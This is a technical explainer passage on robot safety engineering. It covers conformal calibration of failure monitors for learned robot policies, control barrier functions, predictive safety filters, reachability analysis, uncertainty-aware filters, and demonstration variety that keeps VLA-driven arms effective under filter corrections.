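Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of past runs. For a failure monitor, the usual procedure is:

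1. Collect n successful runs and record the highest score in each, because a single crossing of the threshold is enough to stop a run.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a false-alarm target ε, use the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 runs and a 5 percent target, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 percent chance. This argument works for any score, including a badly designed one.

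At 200 runs a day, a 5 percent rate means about 10 false stops a day. A target of 0.1 percent would mean about one every five days, but it requires at least 999 calibration runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Robot experiments often have far fewer. Römer and colleagues calibrated with 10 runs on each of their real tasks, and with 10 runs the formula doesn't work for targets below about 9 percent.

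The 5 percent figure is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might collect. With one set of 99 runs, the true rate will usually be between 2 and 9 percent, or 4 to 18 false stops a day. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) therefore choose a stricter setting that would meet the target for 99 percent of calibration sets. For the bench arm's monitor, that means raising the threshold to the highest of the 99 scores, though the monitor will then miss more failures. The chance that its false-stop rate still exceeds 5 percent is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6 percent.

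### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5 percent of runs would meet the 5 percent bound but detect only 5 percent of failures.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose 4 of the 200 daily runs fail and the monitor detects 90 percent of failures. On average, it will catch 3.6 failures a day and stop 9.8 runs that would have succeeded, so only about 27 percent of its alarms will be correct. Workers may start to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

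The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and wipe up a spill with a towel in a new colour. When they set thresholds using only runs from the original conditions, most of their detectors raised many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. They point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning, but stopping the robot at each alarm would still interrupt tasks it would have completed.

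Podolinsky and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on 14 splits of a simulated benchmark. On familiar tasks, the threshold met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of splits. That is roughly the expected result, because the guarantee holds only on average. With 99 calibration runs and a 5 percent target, the true false-alarm rate is within the target for about 56 percent of calibration sets. On new tasks, the threshold met its target in at most 21 percent of splits.

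Their alternative uses failed runs as well as successful ones, and looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target. If it can't find one, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, depending on the target. When it did return one, both targets were met every time on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm target was met in 40 to 86 percent of cases on new tasks. Returning no threshold is useful because the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

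### Detectors for learned policies

Ren and colleagues' KnowNo system was an early use of conformal prediction with robots that plan in language. A language model proposes several next steps and gives its confidence in each. KnowNo keeps every option above a calibrated threshold and asks a person if more than one remains. Because its calibration examples include the correct answer, its statistical guarantee limits the rate of wrong choices rather than false alarms.

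In 50 trials, a UR5 arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which had been given to the model. It succeeded in 74 percent of trials, close to its 75 percent target, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92 percent of trials. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses, so it doesn't cover physical failures such as dropping a cup.

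Later detectors monitor the movement itself. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs, so no one has to stage failures. Of the nine scores they compared, the most consistent was one that estimates how unusual an embedding is. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left alone. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the two-armed robot. A designer who has to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat less.

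Römer and colleagues' FIPER, also from 2025, raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans are scattered. It measures scatter with entropy because variance would also be high when a robot has two perfectly good ways to grasp something. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a Franka arm folded a rope and a mobile robot pushed a chair. The results depended heavily on how they combined the two scores and set the thresholds:

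| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs stopped | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score, separate threshold at each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The main version of FIPER uses the first rule, which detects most failures but stops about a third of successful runs. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to that version's separate thresholds. Even with the conformal band, the false-alarm rate exceeded the 1 to 10 percent targets, presumably because the tests included changed conditions.

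Seligmann and colleagues made the opposite choice in 2026 with VLA-FAIL, which raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the inconsistency between plans is too high. It needs no failed runs and adds 1 to 2 percent to a VLA's planning time. They tested it on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. On a task with cups, its average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.93 with one VLA and 0.63 with another, so a detector that works on one policy needs to be tested again on the next.

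### Confident errors

Failures are hardest to detect when a model is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low. If all five networks were trained only on aluminium parts, they would probably all estimate about 1 kg for the steel part. The ensemble's measured uncertainty would be almost zero, and the image of the steel part would also be close to the training images. Disagreement reveals missing data only when the networks generalise differently from the data they have.

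Similarly, Lee and Har note that VLAs sometimes ignore an instruction and repeat a memorised movement. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss this because both the embeddings and the plans look normal. They suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is doing the right task. Römer and colleagues object that such checks are slow and raise an alarm only after an error is visible.

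World models can be overconfident as well. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that safety filters built on these models can classify unfamiliar dangers as safe. They therefore treat epistemic uncertainty above a conformal threshold as a hazard in itself and steer the robot away from it. This seems sensible, but it helps only if the uncertainty estimate rises in unfamiliar conditions.

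Yun and Azizan use uncertainty scores to estimate how large an error could be. They find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in their calibration data and multiply it by the uncertainty score of each new input. Suppose the calibration example with the largest ratio has an error of 2 cm and a score of 0.1. A new input with a score of 0.5 then gets a margin of 10 cm. But if one example had the same 2 cm error with a score of 0.001, the margin would jump to 10 m and the robot could hardly move. To keep the method usable, they discard examples whose scores are far from the average. The method worked in simulations of a small car and a four-legged robot, but the discarded examples can include the most important errors, those made with low uncertainty.

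*SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered examples to both training and calibration to prepare for changed conditions. This should help when the changes are similar to the alterations, but engineers have to think of those alterations in advance.

It is more dependable to combine signals that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The wrist sensor measures the steel part's weight as soon as the arm lifts it, however confident the camera-based networks are. Some errors will still go undetected by every score. Seligmann and colleagues say that their detector alone is not enough for robots around people, and the same surely applies to the others.

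### When a warning is early enough

A warning has to come early enough for the fallback to work, and a slow monitor delays the warning. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated benchmark, the VLA plans every 0.4 s, and their probe, VLA-TuG, produces one score per plan. With a monitor like this, the bench arm, which takes 0.3 s to stop, would need up to 0.7 s of notice because the next score could be 0.4 s away.

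Published detection times rarely show whether a monitor can warn of a failure before it happens. Many papers give the average alarm time as a share of the run. In a 20 s run, an alarm at 30 percent comes at 6 s. That is 4 s early if the robot drops the part at 10 s, but 2 s late if the drop happens at 4 s. *FailureSpot* (2026) improves on this by comparing the average alarm time with the average time at which failures began. Podolinsky and colleagues make the comparison run by run, though they count an alarm at the moment of failure as early. Seligmann and colleagues argue that no single moment of failure exists when a robot can pick up a dropped object and try again.

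Filtering out false alarms leaves a robot less time to react. Römer and colleagues found that judging each step separately flagged most of the successful runs, while adding up scores over the whole run detected failures very late, mainly because failed runs last longer. They settled on a sliding window of recent steps. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their plan-consistency score by giving each new value a weight of only 10 percent. With a plan every 0.4 s, the smoothed score takes seven plans, or nearly 3 s, to move halfway to its new level after a sudden change. That may be fine for a robot stuck in a loop but is far too slow for an imminent collision.

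A monitor can have more time to respond if it scores the likely outcome of an action before the robot takes it. Popular Science's *Robots Are Getting A Sense Of Self-Doubt* describes an early version of this idea, in which a Carnegie Mellon drone predicted whether its planned path would end in a crash. The drone flew more than 1,000 m among trees, over twice as far as it did without the predictions.

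*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot arms. One network estimates risk from the current camera image. A second predicts how the image's embedding will change if the robot carries out its next actions, and the monitor scores the predicted state the same way. In simulation with OpenVLA, the monitor raised its alarm on average 45 percent of the way through a failed run when it used only the current image, and 33 percent of the way through when either score could trigger the alarm. Both averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. FIPER had slightly higher balanced accuracy on the same benchmark, 81 percent against 77, but its average alarm came 81 percent of the way through. For a robot that has to intervene, ReAP's earlier warnings are probably worth the small loss in accuracy.

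Podolinsky and colleagues change the training data instead. They suspected that a probe trained on whole failed runs mostly learns to recognise the aftermath of a failure, so they cut each failed run off at the moment of failure. They scored each detector by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. On simulated skills absent from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39 percent and the probe from *SAFE* scored 30 percent. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, they scored 25.8 and 25.1 percent. Random alarms would score about 20 percent at most, so neither detector can yet reliably give the bench arm its 0.7 s on a new task.

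## Turning uncertainty into a limit on action

A safety filter can slow the robot gradually as the uncertainty estimate rises, rather than only after an alarm. Someone still has to decide how much the robot should slow for a given amount of uncertainty. The three main families of filter calculate this differently.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For an arm that must stay at least d_min from an obstacle at distance d, a natural choice is h = d − d_min. The cap on kinetic energy in the damping section works the same way, with h equal to the cap minus the current kinetic energy.

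To stay safe, the robot has to keep h from falling below zero. A rule that applied only at h = 0 would let the arm approach the obstacle at full speed and then demand an instant stop. A CBF filter instead restricts how fast h may fall at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses, in units of 1/second. In the worst case, h falls exactly as fast as the condition allows, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). This curve approaches zero but never crosses it. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays in it.

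The next step turns this into a limit on commands. For many robots, the state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command and f(x) is the motion that happens without one. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

At any given moment everything here except u is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in the command. As Hsu and colleagues set out, the filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the nominal controller's command, u_task:

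minimise ½‖u − u_task‖², subject to the inequality above and the motor limits.

This is a quadratic program, and it is small enough to solve in every control cycle. If u_task already satisfies the constraints, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, with a single inequality written as a·u ≥ b and no motor limit in play, the solution is

u = u_task + a(b − a·u_task)/‖a‖².

Suppose the nominal controller commands the bench arm to move at 0.8 m/s towards a box and 0.6 m/s sideways, but the condition allows only 0.4 m/s towards the box. The filter reduces the speed towards the box to 0.4 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 0.6 m/s, so the arm can still slide past.

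### A speed limit that depends on the error

Suppose the person has left that box on the bench, and the arm moves straight towards it at speed v. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition reduces to v ≤ α(d − d_min). If the distance measurement could be wrong by up to e, the box might be as close as d − e, and the safe version is

v ≤ α(d − e − d_min).

With α = 2 per second, d = 0.8 m and d_min = 0.2 m, the limit is 1.2 m/s when e is zero, 0.4 m/s when e is 0.4 m, and zero when e is 0.6 m. The arm normally works at 1.0 m/s, so at this distance the filter has no effect until e exceeds 0.1 m.

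The arm also travels 0.1v during the delay before a new command takes effect. Subtracting this from the distance gives v ≤ α(d − e − d_min)/(1 + 0.1α). With no measurement error, the limit falls from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s.

The choice of α depends on how hard the arm can brake. An arm that follows the simple limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of αv. At 1.0 m/s, α = 2 requires 2 m/s², well within the arm's 5 m/s². Setting α to 5 would use all of the available braking, and with the heavy part, which halves the braking, α can't exceed 2.5. If α is too high, the arm eventually reaches a state in which no command satisfies both the condition and the motor limits, and the quadratic program is then called infeasible. A low α makes this less likely here but slows the arm sooner than necessary.

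A better design puts the braking distance into h. If the command u is now an acceleration towards the box, a suitable function is

h = d − e − d_min − v²/10,

and the condition becomes u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). Take an arm moving at 1.0 m/s with α = 2 and no error or delay. At 0.8 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it were still moving that fast at 0.5 m, it would have to brake at 3 m/s², and at 0.3 m it would need the full 5 m/s². While h is positive or zero, this filter never demands more braking than the arm has.

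The calculations so far assume that the obstacle is stationary. If a person 0.8 m away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the simple speed limit becomes 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 m/s, so the arm has to back away. The stopping-distance bound calculated earlier required only that the arm be motionless before contact. The choice of h therefore also determines whether the robot must retreat from people.

### When the error jumps

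The error estimate can change faster than the arm can brake. Suppose the arm is 0.8 m from the box and moving at 1.0 m/s, and e is 0.05 m, so the simple limit is 1.1 m/s. Then sunlight hits the camera and e jumps to 0.4 m. The limit drops to 0.4 m/s at once, but the arm keeps its speed for 0.1 s and then needs time to brake. The limit keeps falling as the arm approaches the box. With full braking, the arm stops after 0.2 m, at a measured distance of 0.6 m, which equals e + d_min, the edge of the tightened bound. If e had jumped to 0.6 m, the arm would have stopped 0.2 m past the edge.

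The exponential argument doesn't cover this, because h also falls when e rises. The condition then becomes v ≤ αh − de/dt. A sudden jump in e makes de/dt infinite, so no speed can satisfy the condition. The filter's proof of safety doesn't hold again until h is positive, though the arm may be in no more danger than before, since the box hasn't moved and only the measurement got worse.

When h is negative, the same condition requires it to rise. With d and e both at 0.6 m, h is −0.2 m and the speed limit is −0.4 m/s, so the arm should back away. This is sensible if the space behind the arm is clear. If h is negative because a camera is blinded, that may be hard to confirm, and standing still is often the better choice.

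If the designers forbid the arm to reverse, the quadratic program has no solution. Yun and Azizan handle infeasibility in their CBF filter by adding a slack variable δ, the amount by which a command may break the condition, and penalising it heavily. For the bench arm, that could mean minimising (v − 1)² + pδ², subject to v ≤ −0.4 + δ and v ≥ 0. With a penalty weight p of 1, the arm keeps moving towards the box at 0.3 m/s. It stops only if p is at least 2.5.

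Slack keeps the software running even when the guarantee no longer holds, so the failure can go unnoticed. A sensible system would log δ and hand control to the fallback whenever δ stays above zero. It would also raise e immediately when the sensor gets worse and lower it slowly afterwards, so that a fluctuating estimate doesn't make the arm surge forward. If designers know the largest likely jump, they can also cap the speed so that the arm can always stop within the bound that would apply after the jump.

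### Planning an escape at every step

A CBF filter chooses one command at a time. A predictive safety filter plans a short sequence of commands and accepts the proposed action only if the sequence ends somewhere safe. In each cycle:

1. The nominal controller proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. Every predicted state in the sequence must satisfy the constraints. The last one must lie in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely.
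4. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter plans again.

If a later search fails, the robot follows the rest of the last successful plan, which leads to the terminal set. As with Simplex, each accepted action leaves the robot a fallback for the next cycle.

For the bench arm, the terminal set can be standing still at least 0.2 m from the box. An arm 0.8 m away at 1.0 m/s needs 0.2 m to react and stop, so it would stop at a measured distance of 0.6 m. The predictive filter can therefore allow full speed for errors up to almost 0.4 m, while the simple CBF limit at that error was 0.4 m/s. The predictive filter allows the higher speed because it relies on braking hard at the last moment, which is acceptable for metal parts but not for the mug of coffee.

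Robots don't follow plans exactly, so the filter has to replace each predicted state with a region of possible states. Engineers call the chain of regions a tube. If the error grows by 1 cm per step, a 15-step plan needs a 15 cm margin at its end. The tube can grow until no plan fits between the obstacles, so engineers often add a feedback controller that corrects deviations.

### Computing the recoverable set

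Reachability analysis does most of its work before the robot starts. It treats safety as a game in which one player chooses commands to protect the robot and the other chooses the worst possible disturbances. The result is a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that the robot will ever have if it starts from state x and both players choose perfectly. The calculation starts from the current margin m(x), which is d − d_min for the bench arm, and works backwards in time:

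V_k(x) = min{m(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(next state)},

where w is the disturbance. Once V stops changing, the states with V ≥ 0 make up the recoverable set.

For an arm approaching a stationary box without delay or measurement error, V = d − d_min − v²/10, which is the clearance that remains after full braking. This matches the improved h from above because, as Hsu and colleagues note, V is itself a valid CBF wherever it is differentiable.

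While the robot is running, the filter only needs to look up V. It lets an action through if the worst next state has V ≥ 0, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. No safe filter can interfere less, but the robot may move jerkily near the boundary as the filter switches on and off. Using V as a CBF smooths this motion.

The drawback is the size of the table. With 100 values per variable, a table for distance and speed needs 10,000 entries. Six variables need a trillion, and an arm with seven joints, each with a position and a speed, needs 10²⁸. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximation.

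| Family | What engineers must supply | Work before use | Work in each control cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | A valid h and a model of how commands affect it | Finding h, often the hardest part | A small quadratic program |
| Predictive filter | A model, disturbance bounds and a terminal safe set | Computing margins and the terminal set | Optimising a whole plan |
| Reachability | A model, disturbance bounds and a definition of failure | A table that grows exponentially with the number of variables | A lookup |

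If disturbances are bounded, each family can give a robust guarantee, which covers every disturbance within the bounds. Other guarantees are probabilistic and allow a small chance of failure even when every assumption holds. For those, as with false alarms, a designer should convert the failure rate per control cycle into a rate per hour.

### Unfamiliar measurements

The simple speed limit needs a value for e, and a fixed value will be wrong when the sensor meets something new. Yun and Azizan's ATOM-CBF uses the margin described in the previous section, which grows in proportion to an uncertainty score. If that margin is ε, the filter makes the CBF condition stricter by

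ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖),

where the constants L limit how sharply the terms of the condition can change with the state. The last term grows with the size of the command because an error in the state estimate also distorts the predicted effect of the command.

The underlying theorem guarantees that the robot stays safe if the true error never exceeds ε and the filter finds a solution without slack. There is no proof that ε is large enough in unfamiliar conditions, so Yun and Azizan describe their assurances as empirical.

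They tested the filter in simulation on a small racing car with a laser scanner. Its neural network had trained on round obstacles with a radius of at most 0.5 m. The tests used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m, with 1,000 runs per filter:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
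| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With the ordinary filter, the car always reached the goal when the obstacles were round. The ensemble was better than SCOD at recognising unfamiliar scans, but its scores rose so much that the car often couldn't move. Improving the detector can therefore make the filter worse if nobody rescales the detector's scores.

In a second simulation, a controller steered a four-legged robot at a cube in dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials with the ordinary CBF filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. The test didn't require the robot to reach a goal, so a robot that never moved would also have avoided every collision.

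In the car experiments, the SCOD margin covered the true distance error only about 21 percent of the time and the true heading error 54 percent of the time. The theorem's main assumption was therefore usually false, so the theorem can't explain why there were no collisions. The filter treated each obstacle as a circle drawn around it, and the spare room this left beside a star or a triangle may have helped prevent collisions.

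### Choosing α while the robot moves

ATOM-CBF changes the margin and leaves α alone. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, do the reverse, because the best α depends on speed, surroundings and available braking. Their method, Online Adaptive CBF, doesn't let a neural network set α directly. It samples candidate values and uses an ensemble of four networks to check each one:

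1. The networks predict how close the robot would come to breaking the CBF condition over a short horizon, and how long it would spend nearly motionless.
2. The filter rejects a candidate if the networks disagree by more than a threshold set with conformal prediction.
3. It also rejects a candidate if the average of the worst 1 percent of predicted outcomes is too risky according to any of the four networks.
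4. It applies the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress.

The second step deals with epistemic uncertainty and the third with aleatoric uncertainty. In a simulated landing, an aircraft arrived at 20 m/s. The method kept α low at first, so the aircraft slowed down early, then raised α as the speed fell. The aircraft landed in about 10 s. With a low fixed α it took 13.5 s, and with a high fixed α it crashed into an obstacle.

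Kim and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated trials per method on each of four other systems. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal:

| System | Low fixed α | High fixed α | Online Adaptive CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 22.7% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0% | 1.6% | 96.7% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 14.7% | 46.4% | 99.7% |
| Car-like vehicle | 3.6% | 0% | 93.4% |

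The adaptive method had no collisions. The low fixed α, though supposed to be the cautious setting, led to collisions in 43 percent of trials with the wheeled robot and 93 percent with the car-like vehicle. BarrierNet, a learned method without these checks, collided in 66 and 98.5 percent of trials, respectively.

Adaptation probably accounts for only part of the gap, because the fixed-α baselines generally used a predictive version of the CBF filter, while the adaptive method used the one-step version. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, a simpler method that adjusts α inside the optimisation also did well, at 93.1 percent.

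Kim and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe forever if every chosen α keeps it within its limits over the horizon and it picks a new valid α before the horizon runs out. The learned checks can't establish the first condition. They guarantee only that the disagreement test wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of trajectories that resemble the calibration data, and that the networks predict a low risk. If no candidate passes, the filter gradually lowers the current α, which Kim and colleagues say carries no safety guarantee. Stopping would be a better default near a person.

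### Unreliable predictions

Predictive filters and reachability analysis both depend on a model of what happens next. When that model is a neural network, the filter may approve an unsafe action because the prediction is wrong. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car drives into a region missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe.

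In their filter, UNISafe, the world model compresses camera images into an embedding z, and a separate ensemble estimates the epistemic uncertainty q of each predicted step. The safety margin is then

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − q)},

where ℓ(z) is negative for known failures such as a toppled stack, ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a scaling constant. Reachability analysis on this combined margin, approximated with reinforcement learning, gives a fallback policy that avoids both known failures and unreliable predictions. Because the analysis looks ahead, the filter can also reject actions after which the robot could no longer avoid an uncertain region.

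The score has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because world models tend to produce familiar-looking predictions even for unfamiliar situations. In one simulated driving test, a filter that scored only how familiar the predicted state looked identified 56 percent of the unsafe states, while UNISafe's ensemble score identified 95 percent.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 percent of runs with no filter, 30 percent with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20 percent with UNISafe. A variant that didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty failed in 18 percent of runs, but it ran out of time in 28 percent, compared with 8 percent with UNISafe. UNISafe's failure rate is still far too high for anything that could injure someone.

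Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over, and fewer knocked it over with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. A recording can't react when the filter changes an action, so a policy that keeps attempting the same dangerous move might be a tougher test.

The formal guarantee covers only the uncertainty detector. Like the conformal guarantees for failure monitors, it limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Seo and colleagues say that the filter as a whole has no guarantee, and assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unexpected disturbances.

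Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address the same problem in a predictive filter, UPSi. It is meant for robots that are still learning by trial and error. An ensemble of five networks predicts the motion, and every plan has to stay where

aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance)

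is above a threshold, on average across the state variables. For a single variable and a threshold of 0.9, the epistemic variance can be at most a ninth of the aleatoric variance. Without a rule like this, the optimiser tends to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them. The permitted region grows as the robot collects data.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's predicted regions contain every state the robot could reach. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded, that the networks don't underestimate it, that their average prediction is correct wherever the ratio is high enough, and that engineers know how sharply the robot's dynamics can change. Guaranteeing that the robot stays safe indefinitely also requires a safe controller to start from and further assumptions about the terminal set.

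The version they tested as a filter drops several of these requirements. It uses a simpler calculation of how uncertainty grows, has no corrective feedback, and checks the ratio only along the centre of the tube. They acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantees. The results, all from simulation, are still useful evidence about the certainty rule. UPSi broke fewer constraints during training than XMPSC, an earlier filter without the rule. In training to balance a pole on a cart, UPSi failed to find a plan in 0.75 percent of steps, compared with 7.15 percent for XMPSC. For a drone, the rates were closer, at 0.42 and 0.65 percent.

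Speed is the biggest obstacle to using UPSi on a real robot. Its average time to compute a plan was 0.04 to 0.1 s for a pendulum, depending on the training run, but 10 to 26 s for the drone, by which time a falling drone would have hit the ground. UPSi's last resort is also weak. When it can't find a new plan, it follows the previous one, and when that runs out, it passes on the learning policy's action unfiltered. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot should switch to a verified fallback.

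### Uncertainty about people

Suppose the person at the bench may be about to reach for a part or just walking past. A filter that always assumes a reach will slow the arm for every passer-by. A belief-space filter adds the robot's current probabilities for each intention to its state and accounts for how the next few observations will change them. The arm can then keep moving if those observations will show what the person is doing while there is still room to stop.

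If the arm's software wrongly assigns a high probability to the person walking past just as they reach out, the filter relaxes its limits on the arm when those limits are most needed. The filter is also a neural network, because the combined state has too many variables for a table.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses conformal prediction to check such a filter before deployment. Such a check generally samples situations from the filter's learned safe set, simulates what happens and bounds the failure rate. For example, if 299 independently sampled situations all stay safe, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If too many fail, the engineer has to accept a weaker bound or shrink the safe set, which makes the robot more cautious everywhere.

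Many of the failures may come from situations where the inference is poor. Hu therefore verifies and uses the filter only in a "trusted inference region", the part of the learned safe set where the inference should be reliable. In a simulated interaction between a person and a vehicle, this let Hu certify a considerably less restrictive filter than the standard conformal method did.

The guarantee in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* is probabilistic and depends on exchangeability, which here means that the people the robot meets must behave like those in the verification data. This assumption is hard to satisfy because children, visitors and workers who have learned that the robot always gives way may behave differently. The overall failure rate can also stay within its bound even if the filter nearly always fails in a few situations.

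### Choosing among the families

The choice of method depends first on how many variables the hazard involves. For two or three, reachability analysis is usually best, because it gives the largest recoverable set and leaves little to compute while the robot runs. The families of methods overlap more than one would expect from their separate literatures. For the bench arm and the box, for example, reachability analysis gives a one-line formula that a fast CBF filter can use as h.

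A seven-joint arm has too many variables for a table, so a CBF filter with the braking distance built in is a reasonable default. The main test is whether several constraints can hold at once. A box on the left and a person on the right may each be easy to avoid alone but together leave no permitted command.

Predictive filters are worth their extra computation when reaching safety takes several steps. A car that has to change lanes before it can pull over needs a plan, and a limit based only on its current distance to other cars could leave it with no safe way to do so. But the plan has to be ready within the control cycle, and UPSi's drone results suggest this is still difficult with neural network models.

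A learned filter like UNISafe makes sense for hazards that nobody can express as a formula, such as a wobbling tower. As in the coffee example, it should only tighten fixed limits on speed and force.

Whichever family a designer chooses, an uncertainty score should likewise only add to a minimum margin. Otherwise, a wrong estimate with a low uncertainty score would leave the robot with almost no margin. A fixed minimum does not always slow the robot. With α = 2 and e never below 0.1 m, the simple limit still lets the bench arm run at its normal 1.0 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the box.

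## Keeping the robot useful while it is limited

A safety filter can correct a robot's motion appropriately and still cause the robot to fail at its task. A robot arm may avoid a box but then drop the part it is holding, or wait for a gap that its own safety margins make too narrow to use. Designers can prevent many of these failures, but the remedy depends on whether the filter moves the robot somewhere unfamiliar or stops it from moving.

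### How a correction can ruin the task

Suppose the bench arm runs a policy learned from demonstrations that all went straight from one tray to another, and a box now stands in the way. The filter avoids the box by steering the gripper 15 cm to the left, where no demonstration went. The wrist camera's view there is unfamiliar, so the policy's next action may be poor. The arm might release the part early, or turn back towards the box and trigger another correction. Each bad action can take the arm further from its training data.

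This is a distribution shift caused by the filter. A CBF filter changes each command as little as possible, but many small changes can add up to a long detour. The safety guarantee still holds because it covers only collisions.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a Franka Panda arm and proposed a remedy called InteR-VLA. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs per condition. A vision system located the obstacle, and a CBF filter kept the gripper away from it.

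π0.5 and GR00T were first trained on ordinary demonstrations, in which obstacles were visible but not in the way. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. The filter prevented these collisions, but π0.5 then completed the task in only 5 percent of runs and GR00T in 40 percent.

The filter reduced π0.5's performance more than GR00T's. If runs with collisions count as successes, π0.5 completed 30 percent of sponge runs and 45 percent of drawer runs without the filter, and it lost most of that ability with the filter. GR00T fell from 70 to 40 percent on the drawer but rose from 35 to 40 percent on the sponge.

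### More varied demonstrations

InteR-VLA changes the training data and keeps the filter the same. Each model still got 200 demonstrations per task, but 150 of them now took different routes. In one version, nothing blocked the direct path, and the person guiding the arm used curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. In the other, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the person steered the arm over it or around either side.

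The table shows how often the arm completed the task without a collision:

| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The number of demonstrations was the same in every row, so the improvement came from their variety. In some cases, varied paths did nearly as well as obstacle avoidance, and they don't require anyone to guess the obstacles in advance. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 trained on 100 obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, it closed the drawer safely in 65 percent of runs.

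Huang and colleagues offer a short mathematical argument for this. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the varied ones, and p_s the states the robot visits with the filter on. If a share β of the data is varied, the distance D between the mixed data and p_s satisfies

D(mixed, p_s) ≤ (1 − β) D(p₀, p_s) + β D(p_v, p_s).

Here β is 0.75, so if the varied demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to what the robot will encounter, the mixed data are too. But nobody knows p_s while collecting the data, so that condition is an assumption, and the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

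The improvement also held when the obstacles were larger, of a different type or in a new place. The filtered arm had no collisions, and both kinds of varied training data outperformed ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points in every setting. After training on varied data, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55 percent of runs with two obstacles at once or an unfamiliar gooseneck object, compared with 0 and 5 percent after ordinary training.

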